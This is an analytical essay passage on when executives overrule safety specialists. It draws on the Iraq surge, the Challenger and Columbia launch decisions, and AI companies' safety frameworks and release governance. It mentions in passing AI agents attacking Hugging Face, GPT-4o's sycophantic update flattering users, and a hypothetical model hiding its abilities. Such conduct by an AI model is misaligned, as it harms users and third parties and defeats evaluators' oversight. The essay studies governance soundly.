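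Payne (2023) used the surge and other disputes from the Iraq War to identify ways civilian leaders avoid a political penalty for appearing to go against the military. Bush had the formal authority to order the surge, but he needed enough military support to make the order politically sustainable. A chief executive may likewise need a safety team's visible support to reassure customers or regulators. This gives the team some authority in practice, even if it has no formal authority under the company's rules.

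The president also had more than one source of expert advice. Feaver and Kohn note that some distinguished military professionals favoured the surge while others opposed it, and they ask which view was the "best military advice". They add that leaders such as Abraham Lincoln soon find it hard to choose which generals to listen to. AI executives face the same choice when evaluators disagree. A second opinion can improve a decision, but an executive can also keep asking until someone gives the desired answer, then use it to justify the decision.

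Bush overrode the commanders who opposed his policy, but once he had replaced them, the responsible commander supported it. An AI chief executive could similarly replace a cautious head of evaluation with someone more willing to approve releases and then follow every recommendation, so a later count of overrides would leave out most of what had happened.

The surge is weak evidence that overruling experts works. Duck of Minerva's *Civ-Mil Relations in the 21st Century* points out that Feaver served on Bush's National Security Council at the time, and reports that the journalist Tom Ricks attacked his article. Feaver also relied partly on anonymous interviews. Betts and Desch disputed the case with him in the same journal, in *Civilians, Soldiers, and the Iraq Surge Decision* (2011). Owens credited the new approach with bringing the country close to victory, but he wrote before the war ended.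 Nobody can know how the war would have gone if Bush had followed his commanders' advice.

Owens also cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account that the military worked to undermine Bush's policy after he had decided on it. If the account is accurate, officers who had already had their chance to object were shirking in Feaver's sense.

### Where the comparison with companies fails

Politicians have the right to be wrong because the voters who live with their mistakes can remove them from office. The public has no such power over the chief executive of an AI company.

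The democratic argument has a similar gap even in war, since Iraqis had no vote on the surge. An American election can justify a president's authority to American soldiers and taxpayers, but it much less clearly justifies the decision to foreigners who may die as a result. Nearly everyone at risk from an AI company's decisions is like those foreigners in having no say over who makes them.

The chief executive's financial interest in a release also weakens the comparison. Presidents can gain from their decisions too, for example by winning re-election, but the voters who judge them include many of the people those decisions harm.

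Presidents and chief executives can both remove advisers, as Bush did. But Congress must approve senior military appointments, and it can question the officers afterwards. Unless a company's rules require otherwise, a chief executive can replace a head of evaluation who objects without asking anyone outside the company, which may discourage the replacement from objecting.

Safety specialists have more freedom to leave than generals do. Feaver and Kohn argue that senior officers should not resign in protest, because even a threat to resign would be an attempt to impose the military's preferences on elected leaders. They also fear that leaders would start choosing pliable officers and consulting them only for show. The concern about pliable advisers applies to companies too, since an executive who expects a public resignation may appoint someone docile or stop asking for advice. The objection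 to pressuring leaders is much weaker there, because the public never chose the executive, and a specialist who resigns and speaks publicly may give outsiders their first chance to object.

The two settings also differ in who controls the source of danger. Generals command the weapons, and civilian leaders restrain the generals. In an AI company, executives and product teams control the model, and safety specialists try to restrain its use. A general who disobeys may start unauthorised fighting, while a specialist who blocks a release mostly causes delay. The closest equivalent of civilian control would therefore be public control over the whole company, so the military example gives little support to an executive's control over the safety team.

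### The authority of owners and boards

A defender of executives can reply that legitimate authority can come from sources other than elections. Owners risk their money and choose a board, which appoints and can remove the chief executive. Employees accept this arrangement when they take the job. Elected legislatures allow companies to operate this way, so the public indirectly delegates authority to the chief executive. A specialist who secretly sabotaged a lawful release would also be unelected, and would be substituting their own judgement for that authority.

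This is a good reply to the claim that a chief executive has no right to overrule anyone. It gives staff a reason not to falsify results or deliberately slow their tests, even when they think a decision is foolish. It also supports a chief executive's right to be wrong when the owners bear the cost. If the chief executive ignores expert advice and wastes a billion dollars on a product that nobody buys, the owners lose the money, and the board they chose can dismiss the chief executive.

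The reply is weaker when the risk falls on strangers, because owners can't accept it on their behalf. If legislators have considered a danger and set limits, a company that stays within them can claim some public approval for its decision. If they have set no limits, they may simply not have dealt with the problem yet. A chief executive may then have the legal right to release the model but still owe outsiders a better justification than having the authority to decide.

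### Duties that still apply

Some duties in civil-military theory, such as the duty to advise candidly, make sense without elections. Specialists should give their real estimate before the decision, say how unsure they are, and include options they dislike. Feaver and Kohn warn that the phrase "best military advice" can sound to civilians like a threat, because it implies only one acceptable choice. A safety team that reports only "unsafe to release" can leave an executive feeling similarly trapped. The team would be more useful if it compared the danger of releasing now, releasing to vetted customers, and waiting for a better filter, and then recommended one.

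Executives have a duty to question specialists' advice closely, and this duty matters more for them than for politicians because their claim to authority is weaker. Feaver and Kohn expect officers to obey a lawful order even if nobody consulted them, because elections give the leader the right to issue it. A chief executive has no electoral mandate, so the case for accepting a decision depends more on how the executive reached it. After questioning the specialists, the executive may still overrule them, but should be able to explain their main objection and the reason for rejecting it.

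Executives who overrule specialists also have to take responsibility for the result. Feaver leaves it to voters to judge a president's mistakes, which they can do only if they know who made the decision. Directors, courts and regulators need the same information to judge a company's mistakes. Suppose a chief executive releases a model against the biosecurity team's advice, and someone uses it to cause serious harm. The company could truthfully announce that its experts had tested the model before release, but this would mislead anyone who did not know that the experts had advised against releasing it.

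## Conditions that lead managers to overrule specialists

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with seven people aboard, after managers set aside engineers' concerns. Investigators questioned the people involved and published their findings, so outsiders can follow both decisions closely. The conditions that led to them could easily arise in an AI company.

### The night before Challenger's launch

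On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger the next morning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's two booster rockets, and hot gas leaking through a joint could destroy the shuttle. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber and make it seal too slowly.

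The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed that evening from testimony. At 8:45 p.m., Thiokol began a teleconference with the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. After that flight, a year before, Boisjoly had found jet-black soot in the grease behind a seal. People on the call asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

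George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, after 24 launches without such a rule. He said NASA might have to wait until April under that rule.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed them his photographs again, and his colleague Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad. Both stopped when they saw they were persuading nobody. Jerald Mason, a senior vice-president, then said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that damaged rings had still sealed in tests, and that the second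 ring in each joint would hold if the first did not. Thiokol rejoined the call and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch. Four of the most senior officials responsible for the flight, including the launch director, told the Commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objection. Marshall's managers had considered it a matter for their own level, which Thiokol had resolved. The officials with the final say therefore did not overrule anyone themselves, because managers below them had already turned a recommendation against launching into one in favour. The signed document showed only the recommendation to launch.

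Boisjoly accepted management's right to decide but objected to how it made the decision. He testified that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then make its own decision. In an essay, *Ethical Decisions*, however, he called the private caucus an unethical way of making one. He also testified that managers did not ask him to contribute to the final reasons for launching, and that he disagreed with some of those reasons.

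### The refused photographs of Columbia

As the space shuttle Columbia climbed towards orbit on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck its left wing. The shuttle's designers had once considered foam loss dangerous. A light press of a thumbnail would mark parts of the shuttle's heat protection, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA*. Engineers could see the impact on film but not what it had done to the wing, so they wanted the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

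NASA staff requested pictures three times, and the Board counted at least eight other missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to its account on Spaceflight Now. One manager agreed to explore the first request, but the manager who chaired the team running the mission could find no formal requirement for images, and NASA stopped pursuing them. Furniss reported that the Board's chairman, Hal Gehman, told Congress that bureaucracy had also kept NASA from accepting a government imaging agency's offer to take pictures. On 1 February, hot gas entered the damaged wing during the return to Earth, and the shuttle broke up.

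Challenger's managers rejected their engineers' conclusion, while Columbia's managers denied engineers the evidence they needed to reach one. An executive who gives evaluators two days for a ten-day test does much the same as Columbia's managers did. As Furniss noted, nobody knows whether pictures of the shuttle would have changed the outcome. NASA might have been unable to save the crew even if it had seen the damage, but without pictures it had no reason to attempt a rescue.

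### Five conditions

Managers made both decisions under pressure from a fixed schedule. NASA planned to reach 24 shuttle flights a year by 1990, although the Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and equipment. By 2003 the agency had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and shuttle delays threatened that date. Despite such pressure, NASA had called off Challenger's launch the day before because of crosswinds. Late that evening Mulloy phoned a senior manager because the weather at sea exceeded a written limit, and warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes. He did not mention the seals, for which there was no written temperature limit. Deadline pressure, which AI companies also feel before a release, may therefore do the most harm where nobody has agreed in advance what would justify a delay.

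In both cases managers also reversed the burden of proof. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening its engineers were trying to prove that the boosters would fail. They couldn't, because seals had been damaged on earlier flights without failing. Columbia's engineers had to show that they needed photographs of the wing, but the photographs themselves would have been the best evidence. If the evidence is consistent with any chance of disaster between 1 and 30 percent, a manager who requires proof of safety will wait, while one who requires proof of danger will launch, even if they agree about the evidence.

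Earlier warnings about Challenger's joints had not led to a fix, and each safe flight gave managers another reason to doubt the next warning. The Commission traced the problem to 1977, when a test showed the joints opening under pressure instead of closing. A Marshall engineer reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. Two memos in 1978 and 1979 repeated the objection, and investigators found no reply to either. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that a failed joint could kill the crew. Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the boosters that month, then waived it for six flights in a row. In October another Thiokol engineer opened a report on the stalled repair effort with the word "HELP!" OpenAI's employees had likewise warned about monitoring before the attack on Hugging Face.

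The evidence was hard to quantify partly because nobody had done the calculations. That evening, managers compared the temperatures only of flights on which seals had suffered heat damage, and saw no pattern. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the case, because the temperature cutoff was chosen afterwards and a damaged seal has not necessarily failed. Thiokol also had bench tests from 1985 in which a ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F, lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and had not regained it after ten minutes at 50°F. The engineers could therefore have made a stronger argument, and their failure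 to analyse their own data made them easier to overrule.

Finally, many of the people who should have checked the project depended on it. The Commission found that Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. Lund's position was similarly awkward, since he spoke for Thiokol's engineers but was also a manager at a company whose major customer was NASA. NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency, but only two of his 20 staff worked on the shuttle's reliability and quality, one for a quarter of his time and the other for a tenth. Nobody invited a safety representative to the teleconference. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described organisational barriers that stifled professional disagreement and an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's own rules.

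### A knowing gamble or a gradual change in standards

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that one interpretation, which it attributes to the Commission, has dominated discussion of Challenger. On this view, managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to act. That could mean either that managers understood the danger and risked the crew's lives to keep to the schedule, or that they had stopped seeing it as a danger.

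In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA came to accept the risk through a process she called the normalisation of deviance. A group sees something its design does not allow for, studies it, finds a reason to accept it and carries on. The exception comes to seem normal, so the next, slightly worse case looks like a small step. Nobody has to break a rule or conceal anything. In Vaughan's account, NASA's procedures did not prevent the launch because the managers were mostly following them.

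The record of the joints fits this well. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. When it did, they calculated how much damage a ring could survive. In 1984 they predicted at most 0.090 inches of erosion and relied on a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 percent. In April 1985 a ring in a different joint lost 0.171 inches, although the latest analysis had predicted no more than 0.070. NASA blamed the way it had tested that joint for leaks, changed the test and kept flying. Engineers took part in this as well as managers. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers briefed headquarters together and said it was safe to continue.

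The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) applied Vaughan's term, "normalization of deviance", to both the Challenger and Columbia accidents. The Board reported that foam may have come off the fuel tank on every mission. On about one in ten of the flights for which there was visual evidence, it had come off the same part of the tank as on Columbia's last flight. NASA had come to treat this violation of the original design requirements as routine maintenance.

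Some evidence also supports the view that the managers knowingly gambled. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the repeated flights to Russian roulette, but people can take such a risk without realising it. Hardy said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which is hard to reconcile with a determination to fly whatever the danger. NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times article *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. They had an obvious reason to say so afterwards, but the charts did have gaps.

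Vaughan's account seems the better explanation of the years before the Challenger launch. It is less convincing about the last evening, when the engineers said outright that the cold put this flight outside their experience. Managers could no longer think that everyone considered the risk normal. Even sincere disagreement with the engineers doesn't explain why nobody told the launch director about the dispute.

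The right way to prevent a repetition depends on which explanation is correct. The threat of punishment may deter managers who know they are taking a risk, but it does little to deter those who don't see one. A company worried about normalised deviance would do better to write down its limits before it sees the results, and to have people from outside the project review every exception. Suppose an AI company's rules require an explanation for any sign that a model hides its abilities, but the company releases one model with a small unexplained sign, then another with a slightly larger one. By the fourth such release, an evaluator who objects will seem to be inventing a new standard, as Thiokol's engineers seemed to be when they asked for a minimum launch temperature of 53°F.

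### Ethics staff in technology companies

Interviews with technology workers suggest that some of these conditions also arise in software companies. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Smart and Christin (2023) analysed interviews with workers whose job was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers said their companies' policies, practices and results had little to do with one another. They struggled to get attention for ethics in workplaces centred on product launches. They also found ethics hard to quantify, while their companies rewarded progress on measurable goals.

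These barriers resemble the fixed schedule and the unquantified evidence at NASA. Ali and colleagues also found that workers took on great personal risk when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. This condition is less visible in the shuttle reports. A specialist who faces this risk may raise a concern once, meet resistance and drop it, so the company will have no override to record.

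The research describes the industry before the most capable recent models, and its subjects worked on ethics in general, not specifically on catastrophic risks. An evaluator who can show that a model writes working cyberattacks has firmer evidence than someone who argues that a product is unfair. Because the study is qualitative, it can show how people come to feel overruled, but not how often executives overrule them or whether the executives are wrong.

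### NASA's technical authority

NASA had already tried to strengthen its safety staff after Challenger. NASA reported that, on the Commission's recommendation, it created a safety office whose head reported directly to the agency's Administrator. But elsewhere in the agency, programmes still funded the safety staff who checked them, so those staff were not independent.

After Columbia, the Board recommended a separate technical authority, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would own the technical requirements, and projects would need its approval for any exception. Until then, shuttle managers could waive the rules for their own hardware, as Mulloy did with the launch constraint he had imposed. NASA later organised the authority into three lines of specialists, for engineering, safety and health, each separate from project management.

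NASA also adopted a formal process for dissent. Someone who disagrees with a decision can ask for a review at a higher level. The two sides then write a joint account of the facts they agree on, where they differ and why, and what each recommends. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, the dispute can go up to the Administrator. On the night before Challenger's launch, the launch director would have learned from such a document that Thiokol's engineers objected, if one of them had been willing to start the process.

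Under this arrangement, NASA has to pay for a second line of engineers, and projects have to wait for those engineers' decisions. Specialists who keep their distance from a project may know less about it, but those who work closely with it may gradually come to share the team's view of what is normal. Project engineers may also start to treat safety as somebody else's job.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because they wanted some of the foam on its tank redesigned first. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, was under schedule pressure because the shuttle was due to retire in 2010. He heard their reasons and decided to launch. He accepted a risk to the vehicle, arguing that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. For the same reason, the two officials did not appeal his decision.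 Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67 percent. NASA also changed the tank and inspected the shuttle in orbit, so any improvement in safety might have had little to do with who held authority.

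### Why disasters are a poor guide to overrides

Griffin's decision ended well, and no commission investigated it. Investigators study overrides mostly when people have died, which distorts what anyone can learn from them. Suppose managers overrule engineers before 100 launches, and two of the launches end in disaster. Investigators find deadline pressure behind both and name it as a cause. But if managers faced the same pressure before 90 of the 98 safe launches, it does little to distinguish the bad decisions from the good ones. The managers who looked only at flights with damaged seals made a similar mistake.

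We also can't tell from disasters alone how often overruling a specialist is wrong. If two of 100 overrides ended in catastrophe, a reader of accident reports would see only those two. The other 98 weren't necessarily wise, because a dangerous decision can still turn out well. If the boosters had a 10 percent chance of failing on each of the six flights for which Mulloy waived the constraint, there would still have been a better than even chance that all six returned safely.

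When managers heed a warning, it is hard to know whether the warning was right. If NASA had waited for a warmer day, Challenger might well have flown safely, and nobody would have known whether the engineers had saved seven lives or delayed the launch unnecessarily. To estimate how often executives are right to overrule specialists, a researcher would need every case in which specialists objected, including those where the executive gave way. The five conditions are therefore better read as reasons to examine a decision more closely than as proof that it is mistaken.

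## Writing decision rights into company safety policies

After the Columbia accident, NASA projects needed specialists' approval for any exception to a technical requirement. An AI company could write a similar rule into its safety framework, its published policy for assessing and handling severe risks from its models. OpenAI has given its specialists much less power, and many other companies' frameworks leave it unclear who makes the final decision.

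### From advice to veto

A written rule can give specialists the right to advise, to hear why executives rejected their advice, to share in the decision, or to block it.

Advice is the weakest of these, because executives have to hear the specialists but may then do as they like. It causes almost no delay, since an executive can set a deadline and take whatever the specialists have finished by then. The executive is formally responsible for the decision, but the company can obscure this by announcing that it consulted its experts without revealing what they advised.

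A duty to give reasons leaves the decision with the executive but requires them to explain in writing why they are rejecting a recommendation. Writing the explanation might take an afternoon, or several days if the objection is technical and the executive answers it seriously. This duty probably makes responsibility clearer than any of the other rules, since the document records who rejected the advice and why. But an experienced executive can cite the benefits to users and the plans of competitors without answering the objection. The duty is likely to achieve more if someone who could reverse the decision reads the explanation before the release.

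Under concurrence, both the manager and the specialists must agree to a decision. If they disagree, the project waits until one side gives way or a more senior person decides. An understaffed specialist team can also delay a launch it has no objection to. The manager may check the evaluation less carefully because the evaluators have signed it, while the evaluators may assume that the manager has considered everything else. After an accident, each can cite the other's approval in their own defense.

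If specialists have a veto, no executive can reverse their refusal, and they can delay a release for as long as they want. They are clearly responsible for a refusal, but responsibility for a release is less clear because an executive can say afterwards that the safety team could have stopped it and didn't. The specialists also decide how much danger to accept for a useful product, which is a question of values on which they have no special authority.

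A company can reduce that last problem by limiting the grounds for a veto. Evaluators might be allowed to refuse a release only if a required test is unfinished or a safeguard has failed its test. They could then block a model whose danger nobody had measured, but an executive who understood and accepted a model's danger could still release it.

These rules also affect the people who propose releases. In Landier and colleagues' banking model, the trader pays more attention to the evidence because he needs the risk manager's approval. Requiring concurrence or allowing a veto could have the same effect on a product team. Advice would have that effect only if executives usually followed it.

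Giving safety specialists a veto instead of an advisory role can stop more dangerous releases, but it can also delay more safe ones. Suppose product teams propose 100 releases, of which 10 are too dangerous, and the specialists object to 9 of those 10 and, mistakenly, to 9 of the 90 safe ones. If they have a veto, they block all 18. If they can only advise, and the executive accepts two-thirds of their objections but can't tell the sound ones from the mistaken ones, the company holds back 6 dangerous releases and 6 safe ones. The veto therefore stops three more dangerous releases and needlessly delays three more safe ones, so it is the better rule if a dangerous release does more harm than a needless delay. If only one objection in ten were sound, a dangerous release would have to do more than nine times as much harm to justify the veto. A release that could help someone make a biological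 weapon would easily meet that threshold, but one that might produce a few rude replies might not.

Requiring the executive to give written reasons could work better than either if it helped them recognise sound objections. An executive who heeded 8 of the 9 sound objections and 3 of the 9 mistaken ones would let through one dangerous release that a veto would have stopped, but would avoid six needless delays. It is unclear whether written reasons improve judgement this much.

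Giving more teams a veto also increases the number of safe releases blocked by mistake. If five teams each refuse 5 percent of safe releases, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will block about 23 percent. In practice, some of their mistakes would probably overlap, which would lower the figure.

### OpenAI's wording since 2023

OpenAI (2023) first released its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December of that year. Its preparedness team was to study the risks and send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. When a case called for a decision, the group's chair would forward it to leadership with proposed next steps and share it with the board. The chief executive or a designee then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Leadership could also act without the group, which had no power to "filibuster". This ruled out concurrence,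 which would have required the group's agreement before leadership could act.

The April 2025 version contains the same clause. OpenAI wrote more bluntly that leadership "can approve or reject" the group's recommendations, a power leadership already had. An appendix keeps the board's right to reverse a decision. The order of authority therefore stayed the same, but the board lost some of the information it had received automatically.

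Under the beta, the board would receive documents without asking, and leadership would consult it before appointing the group's members. The 2025 version drops both provisions and the monthly report. The board's safety committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but directors must first suspect that there is something to ask about.

The beta had also limited what leadership could decide. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk, after safeguards, scored "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. In 2025 the company replaced these scores with a judgement about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The advisory group makes this judgement, and leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI had a respectable reason for the change, having come to think it was a flawed method to score risk by rerunning the same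 capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. But a fixed limit restrains whoever is in charge, so removing it makes it more important who decides.

In the 2025 version, the advisory group only advises on whether to accept a risk, but it has some power over what OpenAI examines. It approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm. It also has the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, which makes it harder for a manager to avoid a review by calling a powerful new feature a minor update.

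OpenAI's rules on records come close to a duty to give reasons. The company has to document the advisory group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning. In May 2026 it added the Frontier Governance Framework, but described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The newer framework requires OpenAI to write down why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. The group's recommendations are supposed to inform this justification. But neither framework expressly requires leadership to explain why it rejected a recommendation, so an executive could write a thorough case for a release without mentioning that the advisory group had opposed it.

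In a November 2026 post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI wrote that determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews the reports on every covered release. If the post describes the same process, that review has become optional. The wording could also just be loose, since the post is for general readers, and the post does not amend the framework.

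The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds set out in it. In 2025 the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical", the highest level it defines. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 update, which had left OpenAI to specify the safeguards for Critical models later.

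OpenAI broke no promise, because it had stated only an expectation. Its announcement also described the safeguards it required for Astra. But the company was deciding the requirements for its most dangerous model while that model was awaiting release. Executives can also influence when the company rewrites the rules meant to restrain them.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

An advisory group depends on the specialists who run the tests and write its reports. In August 2026 OpenAI and the Financial Times gave conflicting accounts of what had happened to OpenAI's specialists. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face (summarised for the technology site TNW in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Senior staff in existing teams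 had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of its sale of shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW the next day, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. TNW added the statement to its article and acknowledged that it should have asked for comment before publishing. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

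In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, while OpenAI's answer implies that the head of safety has one. Suppose a model falls just short of the danger threshold in both biology and cybersecurity, and a different specialist reports on each. Someone has to notice that a criminal could combine the two abilities, for example by breaking into a laboratory's computers and then using what was stored there. A head of safety could notice this, but would have less time for it than a team with no other job.

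Disbanding the preparedness team would not have broken the 2025 framework, which doesn't mention the team. The earlier beta had listed the team's duties. The only trace of it in the current rules is in the Frontier Governance Framework, which lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes. A company can therefore reorganise the staff who supply its advisory group with evidence without changing the group's formal rights. An outsider comparing only the written decision rights before and after July would have seen no difference.

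### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's chief executive shares the final decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. If both must approve, the officer has a form of concurrence, but the experts who assess the risks do not, so the officer may accept a risk that they would have refused. The arrangement still has an advantage over OpenAI's because a chief executive who wants to go ahead has to persuade someone whose job is to carry out the safety policy. The value of this check depends partly on who can dismiss the officer and what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree.

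The officer's role also matters. Risk managers often distinguish a first line of staff, who make decisions and are responsible for the resulting risks, from a second line, who advise and challenge them. A bank's traders are in the first line and its risk managers are in the second. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, could not tell which line Anthropic's officer belonged to. An officer who does both jobs may challenge decisions less effectively because they helped make them.

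In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of the policy, which they had examined, with version 3.0. Under the old version, the company had committed to pausing training of more capable models if it could not meet its required safeguards. It had also reserved the right to lower those safeguards if a competitor developed the same dangerous abilities without equivalent protection. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under version 3.0 Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

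Anthropic has also changed how it justifies a decision in writing. It previously relied on separate reports about a model's capabilities and its safeguards, a format OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 was similar to its own. Anthropic's current risk reports include a separate statement on benefits, which makes the value judgement easier to see. But because the promise to pause is now weaker, more depends on that judgement, and on whether the two people making it think Anthropic is far enough ahead to wait.

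The table compares the two versions of OpenAI's rules with Anthropic's current policy.

| | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse or review | What the company must record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 beta | Safety Advisory Group, using the preparedness team's reports | Chief executive or a designated person | The board may reverse; it receives documents automatically | Reports and decisions, open to the board and, with redactions, to staff |
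| OpenAI, 2025 framework and 2026 companion | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | The board may reverse; its safety committee may review decisions and demand reports | The group's decision and reasoning; why the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Anthropic, 2026 policy | Internal experts who draft the risk report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer together | The board and trustees normally learn of the approval afterwards | The danger and, separately, whether the benefits justify it |

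### What twelve frameworks promised in 2025

The broadest comparison of such policies is by Stelling and colleagues for SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. A framework earned 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned and 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

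The median score on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 49 percent, followed by Abu Dhabi-based G42 with 38 and OpenAI with 35. A company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 75 percent, a much larger improvement than in any other part of risk management. Companies could therefore strengthen their governance a good deal by copying one another, without waiting for better science.

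Nine of the twelve companies scored 0 percent on having an executive risk officer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was the only clear example. Seven companies scored 0 percent on internal audit, a check by staff who are independent of the people whose work they examine. An overlapping group of seven scored 10 percent or less on having anyone whose role was to challenge management's decisions.

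Companies did much better at describing how they would decide whether to go ahead, with nine of the twelve scoring at least 50 percent. Thiokol's managers also followed a procedure the night before Challenger's launch. A company can thus have a detailed procedure for making a decision without giving anyone the job of opposing it.

The four other large developers all had weaker governance scores than Anthropic and OpenAI:

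- Microsoft scored 24 percent. It was the only one of the twelve to state explicitly who owned each risk, having delegated that authority to designated senior executives. It also had the highest score for internal audit, at 50 percent.
- xAI scored 16 percent and gave only sparse details about who owned its risks. It wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were material and unjustifiable, which leaves both the judgement and the response open.
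- Meta scored 15 percent. It referred to a specific leadership team, which earned it partial credit for a management risk committee.
- Google DeepMind scored 11 percent. It relied more than Meta on discretionary phrases, such as a statement that it may update its safeguards "if deemed necessary".

Only G42 had a full committee of managers responsible for AI risk, made up of its chief responsible AI officer, two other heads of risk and responsibility, and its general counsel. OpenAI scored 0 percent on this criterion despite having a Safety Advisory Group, presumably because the group advises but does not make decisions. A company could strengthen its framework by combining a committee like G42's with an officer like Anthropic's and named risk owners like Microsoft's.

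These scores measure documents, not behaviour. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company that made detailed promises and ignored them would score well, and that one with a short framework would score badly despite careful private practices. They give the example of xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the usual published report on its testing, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They also scored whether a process existed, not whether it was any good, so an advisory group that never disagrees with the chief executive would earn the same marks as one that does.

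The rankings depend on the method as well. SaferAI gave Meta 21 percent overall and Google DeepMind 20. AI Lab Watch, which also counts evidence from outside the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which placed third, so that ranking calls for some caution. Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic has replaced the policy the researchers examined, and other companies may have revised theirs.

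The low scores nevertheless fit the researchers' broader finding that most frameworks leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Companies have some honest reasons to be vague, since nobody knows exactly what next year's models will be able to do, and a rule that seems sensible now may turn out to block something harmless. A vague rule also protects the people who wrote it. Under a Californian law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what would count as a violation. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to record its reasons whenever it rejects the specialists' advice, but a company can hardly violate a policy that says only that its leadership "may consult" them.

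## Deciding whether to release a model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout ended. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off, but a trial with users had gone well, and the company went ahead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

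A release decision normally has five steps. Specialists test the model, record their findings and recommend what to do. Executives then decide, and the company reviews the model's behavior after launch. Executives can override specialists at any step, and the signs of an override differ by step.

### The tests

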